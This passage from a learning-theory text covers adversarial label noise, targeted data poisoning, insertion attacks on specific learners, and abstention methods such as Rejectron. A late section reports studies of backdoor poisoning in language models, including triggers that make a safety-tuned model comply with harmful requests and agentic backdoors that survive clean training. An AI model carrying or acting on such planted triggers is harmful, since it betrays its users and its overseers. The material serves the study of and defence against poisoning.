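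If a learner's sample size on clean data has the optimal order, the conversion tolerates a noise rate of order (ε/d)·ln(d/ε). This is lower than the Kearns–Li limit by a factor of about d/ln(d/ε). Some classes, such as symmetric functions, allow a much higher rate. For these functions, an efficient algorithm that counts the labels in each layer tolerates a rate of order ε. For conjunctions, Kearns and Li show that an efficient algorithm that outputs a conjunction and tolerates a rate close to the limit would also improve the best approximation they knew for set cover, the problem of covering a collection of elements with as few of the given sets as possible.

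This conversion fails against a nasty adversary. At the same noise rate, the adversary can replace about seven of every 1,000 examples, and one replacement in each run is enough to leave no run clean.

### Does seeing the sample help the adversary?

The adversaries used to prove the lower bounds never look at the sample. The malicious one always supplies v with the wrong label. A nasty one can force an error of 2η by tossing a coin for each copy of v. Blanc's bound of 3η/2 holds for an adversary that picks a corrupted distribution in advance and lets the learner draw independent examples from it. ERM matches the lower bounds for deterministic learners even against adversaries that see everything, so seeing the sample does not change what ERM can achieve with unlimited data. An adversary that sees the sample could still defeat a learner that relies on a small sample or a fast algorithm, as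 the attack on every run shows.

Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant's 2025 result linking label-flipping budgets to corrupted labelling rules also limits this advantage. The learner draws a polynomially larger sample and runs on a random subset of it, so the adversary has to corrupt the large sample without knowing which examples the learner will use. The adversary can no longer put exactly one replacement in each run, because the random selection will leave some runs with several and others with none.

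### From malicious to nasty noise

Random selection does not undo the removal of clean examples. If the adversary has removed every copy of w, a run without corrupted examples still contains no w. Blanc and colleagues asked in November 2025 how much this matters for efficient learners. For learners that work under every distribution, it adds at most about η to the error. If an efficient learner has clean error ε under malicious noise at rate η, another efficient learner has clean error at most

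1.01·(ε(1 − η) + η)

under nasty noise at the same rate.

The proof first uses the result about random selection to replace the nasty adversary with one that picks a corrupted distribution in advance. This distribution still shares at least 1 − η of its probability with the clean distribution D. The shared part, rescaled to total probability 1, is a distribution D′ whose labels all follow f. Each of the learner's examples then comes from D′ with probability 1 − η and from the adversary otherwise, which is malicious noise with D′ in place of D. A learner that tolerates malicious noise under every distribution therefore has error at most ε under D′. The learner may be wrong on all of the part of D that the adversary removed, which has probability at most η, so its error under D is at most ε(1 − η) + η.

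The deterministic floor under malicious noise is η/(1 − η). Substituting it gives 2η, and substituting half of it gives 3η/2. These values match the floors for nasty noise, so the extra η is unavoidable in general. The theorem also extends the ln(m)/m conversion to nasty noise.

Getting the factor 1.01 with a sample size that grows only with ln(1/δ) required a further result. The usual way to make failure rarer is to run a learner several times and test the resulting classifiers on new examples. But a nasty adversary corrupts the training and test examples together, so the test sample is not independent of the classifiers. Blanc and colleagues found a more delicate way to make failure rarer.

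### When the learner works under only one distribution

The proof does not work for a learner designed for one particular D, because such a learner may fail under D′. Blanc and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. They show that for every ratio r, however large, there is a class that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy from uniformly distributed inputs with malicious noise at some rate η, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r.

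In outline, the target function contains a secret key. On most inputs, its labels look random to any efficient algorithm that doesn't have the key. The labels on the remaining inputs encode the key in an error-tolerant code with few 1s. A nasty adversary can replace the few examples labeled 1 in this code, so that only 0s remain. A malicious adversary cannot remove those examples. It can add the same inputs with label 0, but the learner can then locate the 1s by looking for inputs that appear with both labels. To hide them, the adversary would have to create contradictions throughout the code, which would take many times as many false examples.

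The gap is at most a factor of 2 if the malicious-noise learner ignores contradictions, meaning that adding both (x, 0) and (x, 1) to the sample never changes its output. ERM has this property if it breaks ties consistently, since every classifier makes exactly one mistake on such a pair. Against a learner with this property, a malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one. To replace (x, 1), it adds (x, 0), which cancels the original, and then adds the new example. Each replacement takes two corrupted examples, so such a learner that tolerates malicious noise at rate η can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2. Under the same cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues prove that no constant larger than 1/2 works for all such learners.

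## Corruption that depends on the clean sample or on the test point

An adversary can damage a sample while leaving every label correct. Some learners then lose their guarantees, because their proofs require the training examples and the test example to be exchangeable. An adversary who knows the test example can do more harm, even to learners that have small clean error after training on any corrupted sample.

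### ERM and correctly labelled insertions

ERM keeps its guarantee when an adversary who has seen the n clean examples adds more correctly labelled examples and shuffles the sample. A classifier that fits the combined sample also fits the n clean examples. These are independent draws from D, so the zero-mistake swap bound covers every classifier in C that fits them, including any that the adversary's additions lead ERM to choose. With d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 2,144 clean examples are still enough, however many the adversary adds.

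The proof works because it never conditions on the insertions. They can depend on the clean examples, so after conditioning on them, the clean examples would no longer be independent draws. Larsen and colleagues state the result as an expected error of order (d/n)·ln(n/d), the same as for ERM on clean data.

### How insertions defeat the one-inclusion graph

The one-inclusion graph algorithm links labelings that differ on one input and directs the links so that at most d point away from any labeling. It errs only when the test input's link points away from the true labeling. Its error bound of d/(n + 1) on clean data relies on the n + 1 inputs being exchangeable.

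Larsen and colleagues give a counterexample to this using a class of VC dimension 1. D is uniform over 2n inputs x₁, …, x₂ₙ, and each xᵢ has a partner yᵢ that D never produces. The classifier hᵢ outputs 1 on xᵢ and yᵢ and 0 elsewhere, and the target outputs 0 everywhere. For every xᵢ in the clean sample, the adversary adds yᵢ with its correct label, 0.

Let n = 3, so D can produce six inputs. Suppose the training inputs are x₁, x₂ and x₅, and the test input is x₄. The classifiers label them as follows.

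| Classifier | x₁, x₂, x₅ | Inserted y₁, y₂, y₅ | Test input x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, h₃ and h₆ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| h₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| h₅ | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| h₄ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

Without the inserted column, h₁, h₂, h₅ and h₄ each differ from the target on one input, so the target's labeling has four links. At most one of these links may lead away from the target's labeling. There are five ways to direct the links under this rule, and the link to h₄ leads away in only one of them. With the column inserted, h₁, h₂ and h₅ each differ from the target on two inputs, so their links disappear. The remaining link, to h₄, may point either way.

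If the algorithm picks at random among the permitted directions, it is wrong half the time on every input it has not seen. A sample of n draws from 2n inputs misses at least half of them, so the expected error is at least 1/4 for every n, and about 0.30 for large n. Exchangeability fails because the insertions leave the test input as the only x without a partner, which identifies it. In a variant of the construction, order n/ln n insertions force an error of order n^(−0.01), or any other small fixed negative power of n.

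### How insertions coordinate a vote

On clean data, a majority vote over separately trained classifiers removes the logarithm because the classifiers rarely make the same mistakes. An adversary can make them err together by inserting a few examples.

Let D be uniform over 99 inputs, with a target that always outputs 0. The other classifiers in C each output 1 on exactly ten of these inputs, so d = 10. Each set T of ten inputs has its own signal input, which D never produces and every classifier labels 0. A sample of 200 clean examples misses about 13 of the 99 inputs on average. The adversary picks ten of the missed inputs as T and adds two copies of the signal for T.

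Suppose the vote uses an ERM rule that outputs the target unless the training data contain the signal for some T but none of the inputs in T. In that case, it outputs the classifier that is 1 on T. This rule never makes a mistake on its training data. Majority-of-three splits the sample into three blocks, and the two signals land in different blocks with probability about 2/3. Two of the three classifiers then output 1 on the same ten inputs, so the vote is wrong on 10.1% of inputs drawn from D. Without the signals, the vote would have made no mistakes.

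Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that an ERM rule that looks for signals is artificial, so they also treat a rule that picks at random among all classifiers with no training mistakes. They change the class so that the classifiers for T output 0 on the signal for T and 1 on all other signals, and they include a thousand nearly identical classifiers for each T. One correctly labelled signal for T then rules out every classifier except the target and the thousand for T, so a random choice among those left is wrong with probability 1000/1001.

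An adversary can force an error of order (d/n)·ln(n/d) with 2n/t insertions when the learner takes a vote of classifiers that each train on at least t examples. Hanneke's recursive algorithm, bagging and majority-of-three train each classifier on a constant fraction of the sample, so a constant number of insertions removes their advantage over ERM.

The adversary cannot raise the error of majority-of-three much above that. Each block contains about n/3 clean examples, and the ERM bound applies to each of the three classifiers. The vote is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong, so its error is at most half the sum of their errors.

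### Insertions chosen in advance, and the open question

If the adversary must choose its insertions before seeing the clean examples, the one-inclusion graph algorithm recovers its error bound of d/(n + 1), where n is the number of clean examples. The n clean inputs and the test input remain exchangeable when the insertions are held fixed. The full set of inputs is the same whichever of these n + 1 inputs the algorithm has to predict, so it builds the same graph each time. At most d links lead away from the target's labeling, so at most d of the n + 1 predictions are wrong.

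When the adversary sees the clean examples, the best possible rate is unknown, even for a constant number of insertions. It lies between d/n, which no learner can beat even on clean data, and ERM's rate of (d/n)·ln(n/d). The constructions above defeat only particular algorithms, since a majority vote over the whole class C makes no mistakes in any of them.

Random selection from a larger sample limited what a nasty adversary gains by seeing the data, but it does not help here because it requires polynomially more examples and the unresolved gap is only logarithmic. Even less is known about partial classifiers, which may be undefined on some inputs. The ERM guarantee does not carry over to them, and the one-inclusion graph is the main tool for learning them from clean data. Larsen and colleagues leave open whether any learner's error goes to zero for classes of partial classifiers under these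 insertions.

### Why a small average error does not protect one test point

In a targeted attack, the adversary sees both the training sample and the test example before changing up to ηn training examples. A bound on clean error means that each possible corrupted sample yields a classifier that is wrong on few inputs. But different corrupted samples can produce mistakes on different inputs, and the adversary picks the sample after seeing the test example, aiming for a mistake on that example.

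Let η = 0.01, and suppose C shatters 21 inputs, one with probability 0.9 and the other 20 with probability 0.005 each. A sample of 10,000 contains about 50 copies of each rare input, and the adversary may change 100 examples. An adversary that does not know the test example can relabel all copies of about two rare inputs, or half the copies of about four, so it can cause a clean error of at most about 2%. An adversary that knows the test example can wait until the test input is a rare one and relabel its 50 or so copies. The resulting classifier has a clean error of only 0.5%, but it mislabels the test example. The test input is rare with probability 10%, so ERM mislabels the test example with probability 10%.

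A better learner can at best halve this error. Suppose fair coin flips decide the correct labels of the rare inputs. The adversary can show the learner a sample in which every copy of the test input has label 0, or one in which every copy has label 1. If the learner predicts the same label in both cases, it is wrong half the time. If its predictions differ, the adversary chooses the sample that produces the wrong prediction. So the learner errs on at least half of the vulnerable test examples, or 5% of all test examples.

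Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, 2022) turn this into a lower bound on the error of dη/32, capped at 1/100, for every sample size of at least 1/η. The bound also holds for randomised learners. The best achievable error does not depend on d if the adversary does not know the test example, because one budget then has to cover all the inputs. A targeted adversary can use the whole budget on whichever input is tested.

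### Partition and vote

When the labels follow a target in C, Hanneke and colleagues match this order with a deterministic learner. It splits the sample into about 7ηn blocks, trains the one-inclusion graph algorithm on each block, and takes a majority vote. This vote is used to limit the influence of any one training example, unlike the votes used to remove the logarithm.

If d = 10, η = 0.0001 and n = 100,000, the adversary can change ten examples. There are 70 blocks of about 1,430 examples, and each block's classifier has expected error at most 0.7%. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least a sixth of the classifiers would mislabel the test example before any attack is at most 6 × 0.7%, or 4.2%. Ten changes alter at most ten blocks, which is less than a sixth of them. So with probability at least 95.8%, fewer than a third of the classifiers are wrong after the attack, and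 the vote is right. In general, the vote is wrong with probability at most 42dη.

Fewer blocks give a better constant. With 40 blocks of 2,500 examples, each classifier has expected error at most 0.4%. The adversary can alter a quarter of the blocks, so the vote fails only if another quarter of the classifiers were already wrong. The probability of that is at most 4 × 0.4% = 1.6%. In general, the bound is about 16dη, still far above the lower bound of dη/32.

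More data does not reduce the error if η stays fixed, because the adversary's budget grows with the sample. The learner gets more blocks but not larger ones. If the adversary can change only a fixed number k of examples, then η = k/n and the bound is proportional to dk/n, which falls as n grows. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody had already shown that learning is possible when the corrupted fraction goes to zero.

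Because the blocks do not overlap, the learner can also certify that a prediction will withstand a given number of changed examples. Suppose 55 of 70 classifiers vote for label 1 and 15 for label 0. Each changed example affects only one vote, so a tie requires at least 20 changes, and 19 changes cannot alter the prediction. The certificate does not guarantee that the prediction is correct.

The vote may lie outside C. For halfspaces, Hanneke and colleagues also give a proper version, which outputs a halfspace with error at most 20d³η.

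### Deterministic learners and the poisoned coin

The situation changes when even the best classifier in C makes mistakes. The simplest case has a single input x and two classifiers, one that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1. The label of x is a coin toss that gives 1 with probability p. The adversary changes up to ηn of n tosses, knowing how the next toss came out. The learner sees the n tosses after these changes and has to predict the next one. Without poisoning, a learner with enough data predicts the more likely outcome and is wrong with probability close to min(p, 1 − p). A learner's excess error is its probability of error minus min(p, 1 − p).

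Consider a learner that predicts the majority of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. The number of 1s has a standard deviation of 50, so it rarely differs from 5,000 by more than 150. The adversary can put the majority on the wrong side more than 99.8% of the time by changing 150 tosses, 1.5% of the sample. With a million tosses, changing 0.15% is enough. Larger samples make this learner more fragile, because the typical lead is a smaller share of the sample.

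Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has this weakness. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts 1 after n clean tosses of a coin with bias p. If F(0) is not 0 or F(1) is not 1, the learner fails on a coin that always lands the same way. Otherwise F goes continuously from 0 to 1, so F(q) = 1/2 for some bias q. By Talagrand's inequality, nearly every sample at this bias (weighted by probability) is within order √(n ln n) changes of one that leads to the opposite prediction. The adversary chooses bias q and makes the learner wrong with probability 1 − O(1/n).

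No deterministic learner can therefore guarantee an error below about 2τ, where τ is the lowest noisy error in C. Hanneke and colleagues give a deterministic learner with error at most a constant times τ plus a constant times dη. This bound is useful when τ is small, but not when the labels are as noisy as fair coin flips.

A randomised learner can avoid the collapse by picking about 1/η tosses at random and predicting their majority. With η = 0.01 and a fair coin, the adversary can raise the share of wrong outcomes in the sample from 50% to 51%. The majority of 101 randomly chosen tosses is then wrong with probability about 58%, while the majority of all the tosses in a large sample would be wrong almost every time. The small subsample gives a less accurate estimate of the bias, but its random variation is larger than the shift the adversary can cause.

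### Why randomised learners still lose √η

Chornomaz and colleagues show that no randomised learner can bring the excess error below order √η. Suppose that after seeing the toss to be predicted, the adversary can shift the coin's bias by η before the learner draws its sample. If the outcome is 1, it lowers the bias to p − η, and if the outcome is 0, it raises it to p + η. At p = 1/2 the learner's error is then

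½·(1 − F(½ − η)) + ½·F(½ + η),

which exceeds 1/2 by half the difference between the two values of F. For every other p, the excess error is at least

½·(F(p + η) − F(p − η)).

Let η = 0.0001 and divide the biases from 0.49 to 0.51 into 100 intervals of width 2η. A reasonable learner should mostly predict 0 at 0.49 and 1 at 0.51. If F(0.51) is below 5/6, the learner predicts the less likely outcome more than a sixth of the time. Each such prediction raises its error by 0.02, so its excess error is above 0.33% even without poisoning. The same happens if F(0.49) is above 1/6. Otherwise F rises by at least 2/3 over the 100 intervals, and by the formula, the average excess error at their midpoints is at least ½ × (2/3)/100, which is also 0.33%. So there is always some bias at which the learner has excess error of at least a third of √η when an adversary can change one toss in 10,000.

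An adversary who edits the finished sample can imitate the shift by flipping each suitable toss with a small probability. The number of flips varies, but it stays below 2ηn except with probability e^(−ηn/3), so the variation changes only the constant.

A class of VC dimension d gives d coins, one for each input in a shattered set, and each coin has about n/d tosses in the sample. The adversary knows which coin the learner must predict, so it can use its whole budget on that coin and corrupt a fraction dη of its tosses. This suggests an excess error of order √(dη). But the adversary has to fix all the biases in advance, and if they followed a pattern, the learner could infer one coin's bias from the others. Chornomaz and colleagues therefore draw each bias independently from one distribution that is hard for every learner. The resulting lower bound is √(dη)/36 when n is large enough and η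 is below 1/d.

The hard cases come from the same finite list for every sample size n. For any given learner, at least one of them must therefore be hard at infinitely many sample sizes, so more data alone cannot let the learner avoid the bound on every fixed distribution.

### The exponential-weights learner

For a matching upper bound, the learner has to be accurate and also change its predictions little when the adversary edits the sample. With a finite class of m classifiers, Chornomaz and colleagues output each classifier h with probability proportional to

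e^(−t·L(h)), where t = √(ln m/η)

and L(h) is the mistake rate of h on the training sample. A very large t would turn this into ERM, while t = 0 would ignore the data.

The learner is accurate because a classifier whose mistake rate exceeds the lowest by g gets at most e^(−tg) times the weight of the best one. On average, the learner chooses a classifier whose mistake rate is at most (ln m)/t above the lowest.

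The learner is stable because changing a fraction η of the examples changes every L(h) by at most η. Each weight then changes by a factor of at most e^(tη), and so does their total, so each probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2tη). The probability of predicting 1 on the test input therefore changes by at most 2tη. Increasing t makes the learner more accurate but less stable. With the chosen t, the errors from inaccuracy and instability are both of order √(η ln m). The usual sampling error, of order √(ln m/n), is no larger when n ≥ 1/η.

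For the coin, m = 2. With η = 0.0001, t is about 83, and the loss in accuracy is at most 0.83%. Changing one toss in 10,000 then changes the probability of predicting 1 by at most 0.42%.

If the class C is infinite, the learner first reduces it to a finite one. It draws a random subsample of about √(d/(4η)) examples and keeps one classifier from C for each labeling that C gives the subsample's inputs. With d = 10 and η = 10⁻⁶, the subsample has about 1,580 examples, and the chance that the adversary changed any of them is at most about 0.3%. By the swap argument for zero mistakes, two classifiers that agree on the whole subsample very probably disagree only on a region of small probability under D, so each classifier in C has a close substitute among those kept. The learner then runs exponential weights on the kept classifiers, using a separate half of the sample.

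The excess error is at most 36√(dη)·ln(e/(dη)) for η below 1/(4d) and n ≥ 1/η. This matches the lower bound apart from constants and the logarithm. The constants are large, so with d = 10 the bound is below 1 only if η is below about 4 × 10⁻⁷.

These bounds assume that the adversary cannot see the learner's random choices, but the learner can make those choices so that seeing them would not help. For each test input, the learner computes the probability P of predicting 1, and it outputs 1 if a single random number r between 0 and 1 is at most P. Whatever r is, the adversary's best plan is to minimize P when the correct label is 1 and maximize P when it is 0. For a known r the learner is deterministic, and some coin bias would make it fail badly, but the adversary must fix the distribution before r is drawn, so it cannot match the bias to r.

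### Poisoning measured in language models

Much of the text that large language models train on comes from the public web, where an attacker can plant documents. Many experiments study backdoors, in which the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in its input. A backdoor resembles a targeted attack, except that the attacker also chooses the test input.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoor that makes models produce gibberish after a trigger. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Planting 100 poisoned documents did not work, but planting 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.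 The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller tests. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% to make it switch from English to German. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests, with a backdoor that made it comply. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor's success.

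The timing of the poisoned examples mattered as well as their number. The model needed more of them when many arrived in the same training step, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. ERM, by contrast, does not depend on the order of the examples. Souly and colleagues also caution that they tested only simple behaviours, and their pretraining backdoors did not survive later training in their follow-up tests.

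In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more complex behaviour in models that act as agents, and the backdoor did survive later training on clean data. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the most effective version succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for 1.7 billion and 93% for 4 billion. All three models trained on 100 billion tokens, so they saw the same number and the same fraction of poisoned tokens. The increase therefore comes from model size and cannot show whether number or fraction matters more. The attack still sometimes succeeded on the largest model when 0.0005% of the tokens were poisoned, which is about 500,000 tokens, compared with about 420,000 in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues.

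Larger models are not always more vulnerable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), planted public comments made models favour one option over another, without any trigger. In the smallest model, the preference shifted by 3 percentage points at a poisoning rate of 0.001% and by 19 points at 0.1%. The effect was roughly the same across model sizes before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. After tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

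A near-constant number of poisoned documents is consistent with the bound of order dk/n for k changed examples, which falls as the clean data grow. The bound is for test examples drawn from D, and a trigger practically never occurs in D. An ordinary input that has probability q under D appears about qn times in the clean data. An attacker has to outweigh those copies to change the prediction on that input, so the number of poisoned examples must grow with n. If a trigger is absent from the clean data, the attacker has no clean copies to outweigh and needs only enough examples for the model to learn the rule, so their share of the data can shrink towards zero. The fine-tuning experiment fits this explanation, because the extra clean data were ordinary instructions without the trigger.

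Bounds on average error in terms of η are also consistent with the measurements. A backdoored model can misbehave on every input that contains the trigger and still have almost no clean error, and the poisoned models of Souly and colleagues behaved normally without the trigger. The corrupted fraction does matter for average quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted larger shares of the training text. The models predicted clean text less well, and the loss in quality grew roughly as a power of the corrupted fraction, with an exponent that depended on model size and training time.

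None of these experiments tests the theorems directly, because predicting the next token is not binary classification and the usual training methods are neither ERM nor partition and vote. Even if the theorems applied, their bounds would be too weak to be useful. For the 13-billion-parameter model, η was about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. If d is at least the number of parameters, dη is above 20,000, so an error bound of order dη guarantees nothing, even for ordinary test inputs.

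## Hostile test examples and classifiers that may abstain

Against an adversary who chooses the test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues let the learner abstain. Their model has four steps:

1. The learner trains a classifier h on n clean examples.
2. A further n ordinary test inputs arrive from D.
3. The adversary, who knows f, h, both samples and the learning algorithm, replaces as many of these test inputs as it likes. Their correct labels still follow f.
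4. The learner sees the resulting test inputs without labels. It decides where to use h and where to abstain.

Two quantities measure success. The test error is the share of the final n test inputs that the learner classifies wrongly. Wrongful abstention is the share of the original n ordinary inputs on which the learner would abstain. Abstaining on hostile inputs is not penalized, since a learner should be free to abstain on an entire test set if all its inputs are strange.

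### Why the learner must abstain and see the test inputs

If D always produces the same input, the training data give no information about any other input, and only abstention can prevent mistakes there. But learning an interval on a line shows that abstention alone is not enough. Suppose all n training labels are 0, so the true interval may lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs. A learner that must decide where to abstain before seeing the test inputs has to abstain in every gap, which means abstaining on almost every ordinary input. Otherwise the true interval may lie in a gap where the learner does not abstain, and the adversary can place the whole test set inside that interval.

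A learner that sees the test inputs can abstain in gaps that contain more than k of them and predict 0 elsewhere. The true interval contains no training input, so it fits inside one gap, and the learner makes at most k mistakes. With n = 100,000 and k = 1,000, the test error is at most 1%, and the learner abstains in at most 99 gaps. An average gap holds one ordinary test input, but the adversary can add test inputs to the 99 gaps that hold the most ordinary ones. Those gaps hold about 11 ordinary inputs each, so wrongful abstention can reach about 1.1%.

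### The Rejectron algorithm

Rejectron extends this idea to every class of finite VC dimension. It looks for classifiers that fit the training data as well as h but disagree with h on many test inputs. The training data do not determine whether h or the other classifier is right, so the learner abstains where they differ.

1. Use ERM to find a classifier h that fits the training examples. At first, accept every input.
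2. Give each classifier c in C a score: the share of test inputs that are still accepted and on which c and h disagree, minus Λ times the share of training inputs on which they disagree. Find the c with the highest score.
3. If this score is at most ε, stop. Classify the accepted inputs with h and abstain on the rest.
4. Otherwise, stop accepting the inputs on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

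For clean labels, Λ is n + 1. A single disagreement with h on the training data then lowers a classifier's score by (n + 1)/n, which is more than any classifier can gain on the test inputs. Since h itself scores zero, every classifier that the algorithm picks agrees with h on the whole training sample.

Suppose the classifiers are thresholds, the true cut-off is 0.50, and the training inputs are 0.12, 0.25, 0.42, 0.61 and 0.83. ERM may choose a classifier h with a cut-off of 0.60, which fits all five. The adversary then submits the test inputs 0.08, 0.55, 0.56, 0.57 and 0.91, and h is wrong on the middle three. A cut-off of 0.50 also fits the training data and disagrees with h on those three of the five test inputs, so it scores 0.6, which is above ε = 0.2. The learner therefore stops accepting inputs from 0.50 up to 0.60. No other threshold that fits the training data disagrees with h on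 the two remaining test inputs, so the algorithm stops, with no mistakes on the inputs it still accepts.

ERM can also do the search in step 2. We run it on an artificial data set with Λ copies of each training input, each with the label h gives it, and one copy of each accepted test input, with the opposite of h's label. The classifier with the fewest mistakes on this data set has the highest score.

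### Test error and the number of rounds

The test error is at most ε for every training sample and every choice of test inputs, and the proof uses no probability. The target f is in C and agrees with h on every training input, so f's score equals the share of test inputs that the learner accepts and h gets wrong. That share is the test error, and no score exceeds ε when the algorithm stops.

Each round before the last removes more than εn of the n test inputs, so the algorithm finds fewer than 1/ε classifiers before it stops.

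### Wrongful abstention

Let c₁, …, c_T be the classifiers the algorithm finds. The learner abstains on any input where h, c₁, …, c_T do not all agree. They all agree on every training input, so the learner never abstains there. The training inputs and the ordinary test inputs are independent draws from D, so we can swap them in pairs and apply the two-sample bound.

The hostile inputs play no part in the swap. They influence which classifiers the algorithm finds, but the bound covers every choice of T + 1 classifiers from C. It therefore holds even though the adversary sees both samples first. By the count for combined classes, the abstention regions produce at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) patterns on the 2n points. With probability at least 1 − δ, wrongful abstention is at most

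(d(T + 1)·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n ≤ (2d/(εn))·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)/n,

because T + 1 is at most 2/ε. A smaller ε reduces the test error but allows more rounds and more abstention. Both quantities are at most ε if we set

ε = √(2d·log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n.

For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.059. The ordinary two-sample bound, with the same rough count, guarantees an error of at most 0.0018 on a second sample from D. For a guarantee of 1%, Rejectron needs about 4.6 million training examples and as many test inputs, while the ordinary bound needs about 15,000 examples.

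Some of this difference comes from rounding. At ε = 0.059 there are at most 16 rounds, so the bound on wrongful abstention before rounding is only 3.0%. Setting ε = 0.0425 keeps both quantities below 4.3%.

The same proof works when the training data includes inserted examples, as long as their labels are correct. The learner sets Λ above the total number of training examples and still abstains on none of the n clean examples.

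### Why the square root is unavoidable

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee an expected sum of test error and abstention below order √(d/n). Let D be uniform over 8n inputs, and let C contain the classifiers that output 1 on exactly d inputs. The adversary takes a set of k inputs, chooses d of them at random to be the only inputs with label 1, and draws its test inputs uniformly from the set. The training sample contains at most about an eighth of these k inputs.

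On inputs it hasn't seen, the learner can abstain, predict 0 or predict 1. If it abstains, it does so on nearly k/(8n) of ordinary inputs. If it predicts 0, its test error is nearly d/k. If it predicts 1, it is wrong almost everywhere. The product of the first two rates is about d/(8n) for every k, so the adversary does best by making them equal, with k = √(8dn). For d = 10 and n = 100,000, k is about 2,800, and every option leads to an abstention or error rate of at least about 0.3%.

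More unlabelled test inputs do not help here, because their distribution is the same whichever inputs have label 1. A second construction shows that a small test set also limits the learner. To reduce the sum of the two losses to ε, the learner needs on the order of d/ε² training examples and d/ε² test inputs.

### Future test inputs

The guarantees so far concern one particular test set. If the test inputs are independent draws from a distribution Q, a user may want to apply the same abstention rule to future inputs from Q. Goldwasser and colleagues call this PQ learning, where P is the training distribution, called D here. In the worked case, Rejectron guarantees an error of at most 19.9% on future inputs from Q and an abstention rate of at most 9.9% on inputs from D.

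The abstention rate under Q is at most the rate under D plus the total variation distance between the distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give any event. This bound can be very loose. Suppose a classifier of edible mushrooms trains on 100 equally common species, and the test data contain nine of these and one new species, all equally common. The distance is 0.91, but the learner needs to abstain only on the new species, which makes up a tenth of the test data. A second bound covers such cases. On inputs that are at most ten times as common under Q as under D, the learner abstains at most ten times as often under Q.

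A variant called URejectron ignores the training labels and looks for two classifiers in C that agree on the training inputs but differ on many test inputs. It has the same guarantees for a fixed test set but may abstain more often. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a one-round version on handwritten letters. Half the adversarial test images were near-copies of a few letters that the classifier got wrong. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides when to abstain without using the test set, misclassified the copies. The one-round version had a low error and abstained on few ordinary letters.

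### Relabelling under Massart noise

Wrong training labels can make the default version of Rejectron fail. If h fits a wrong label, f disagrees with h on that training input, which lowers f's score by more than 1. The algorithm can then stop while h is still wrong on many test inputs.

For Massart noise, Goldwasser and colleagues clean the labels first. They run ERM on a separate noisy sample of N examples, and use the resulting classifier to relabel the n training inputs. If all the new labels are correct, the guarantees for clean data apply. By the union bound, this has probability at least 1 − δ/2 if the relabelling classifier has clean error at most δ/(2n). The Massart inequality converts this into a condition on excess noisy error, which must be at most δ(1 − 2η)/(2n). The agnostic sample size grows with one over the square of this number, so N has order

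n²(d + ln(1/δ))/(δ²(1 − 2η)²).

For d = 10, n = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.2, this is about 150 trillion examples, before any constant factor.

The agnostic bound doesn't use the fact that every label is more likely to be right than wrong. The bound of Massart and Nédélec does, and it reduces N considerably. The expected number of wrong new labels is n times the expected clean error, so it is enough to bring that error down to δ/(2n). This takes order

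dn·ln(n/δ)/(δ(1 − 2η)²)

examples. The factor n² becomes n and δ² becomes δ, in exchange for a logarithm. With the explicit constants of the two-step proof for infinite classes, about 15 billion examples are enough in the worked case.

### Wrong labels in both training and testing

If ERM can't remove the wrong labels, the learner can lower Λ so that f keeps a good score despite some disagreements with h on the training data. Suppose a fraction η of the training labels disagree with f. ERM's classifier h then disagrees with f on at most 2η of the training inputs, as with a label-flipping budget, so f loses at most 2Λη from its score. When the algorithm stops, h disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε + 2Λη of the test inputs, counting only those that the learner accepts. If a fraction η′ of the test labels also disagree with f, the test error is at most

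ε + 2Λη + η′.

With a smaller Λ, the learner may abstain on some training inputs. Each classifier the algorithm picks has a positive score, so the share of test inputs it removes is more than Λ times the share of training inputs on which it disagrees with h. The total share of test inputs removed can't exceed 1, so the learner abstains on at most 1/Λ of the training inputs. The multiplicative swap bound then limits wrongful abstention to 2/Λ plus a term of order (d ln n)/(εn). With Λ = 1/√η, the bounds on errors and on wrongful abstention both have order √η, apart from η′ and the terms that shrink with n. The argument holds for any wrong labels, including those chosen by an adversary who has seen the sample.

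Goldwasser and colleagues prove that Rejectron has test error at most 2√(2η) + 2η′ and abstention rate at most 4√(2η) when examples are independent and some f in C has error rate at most η on the training source and at most η′ on the test source. Both bounds have an additional term of order √(d ln n/n), and the learner must know η to set Λ. With η = η′ = 0.01, the bounds guarantee only a test error below 31% and an abstention rate below 57%, even with unlimited data.

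The square root of η is unavoidable too. No learner can guarantee that the expected sum of test error and abstention is below

max(√(η/8), η′).

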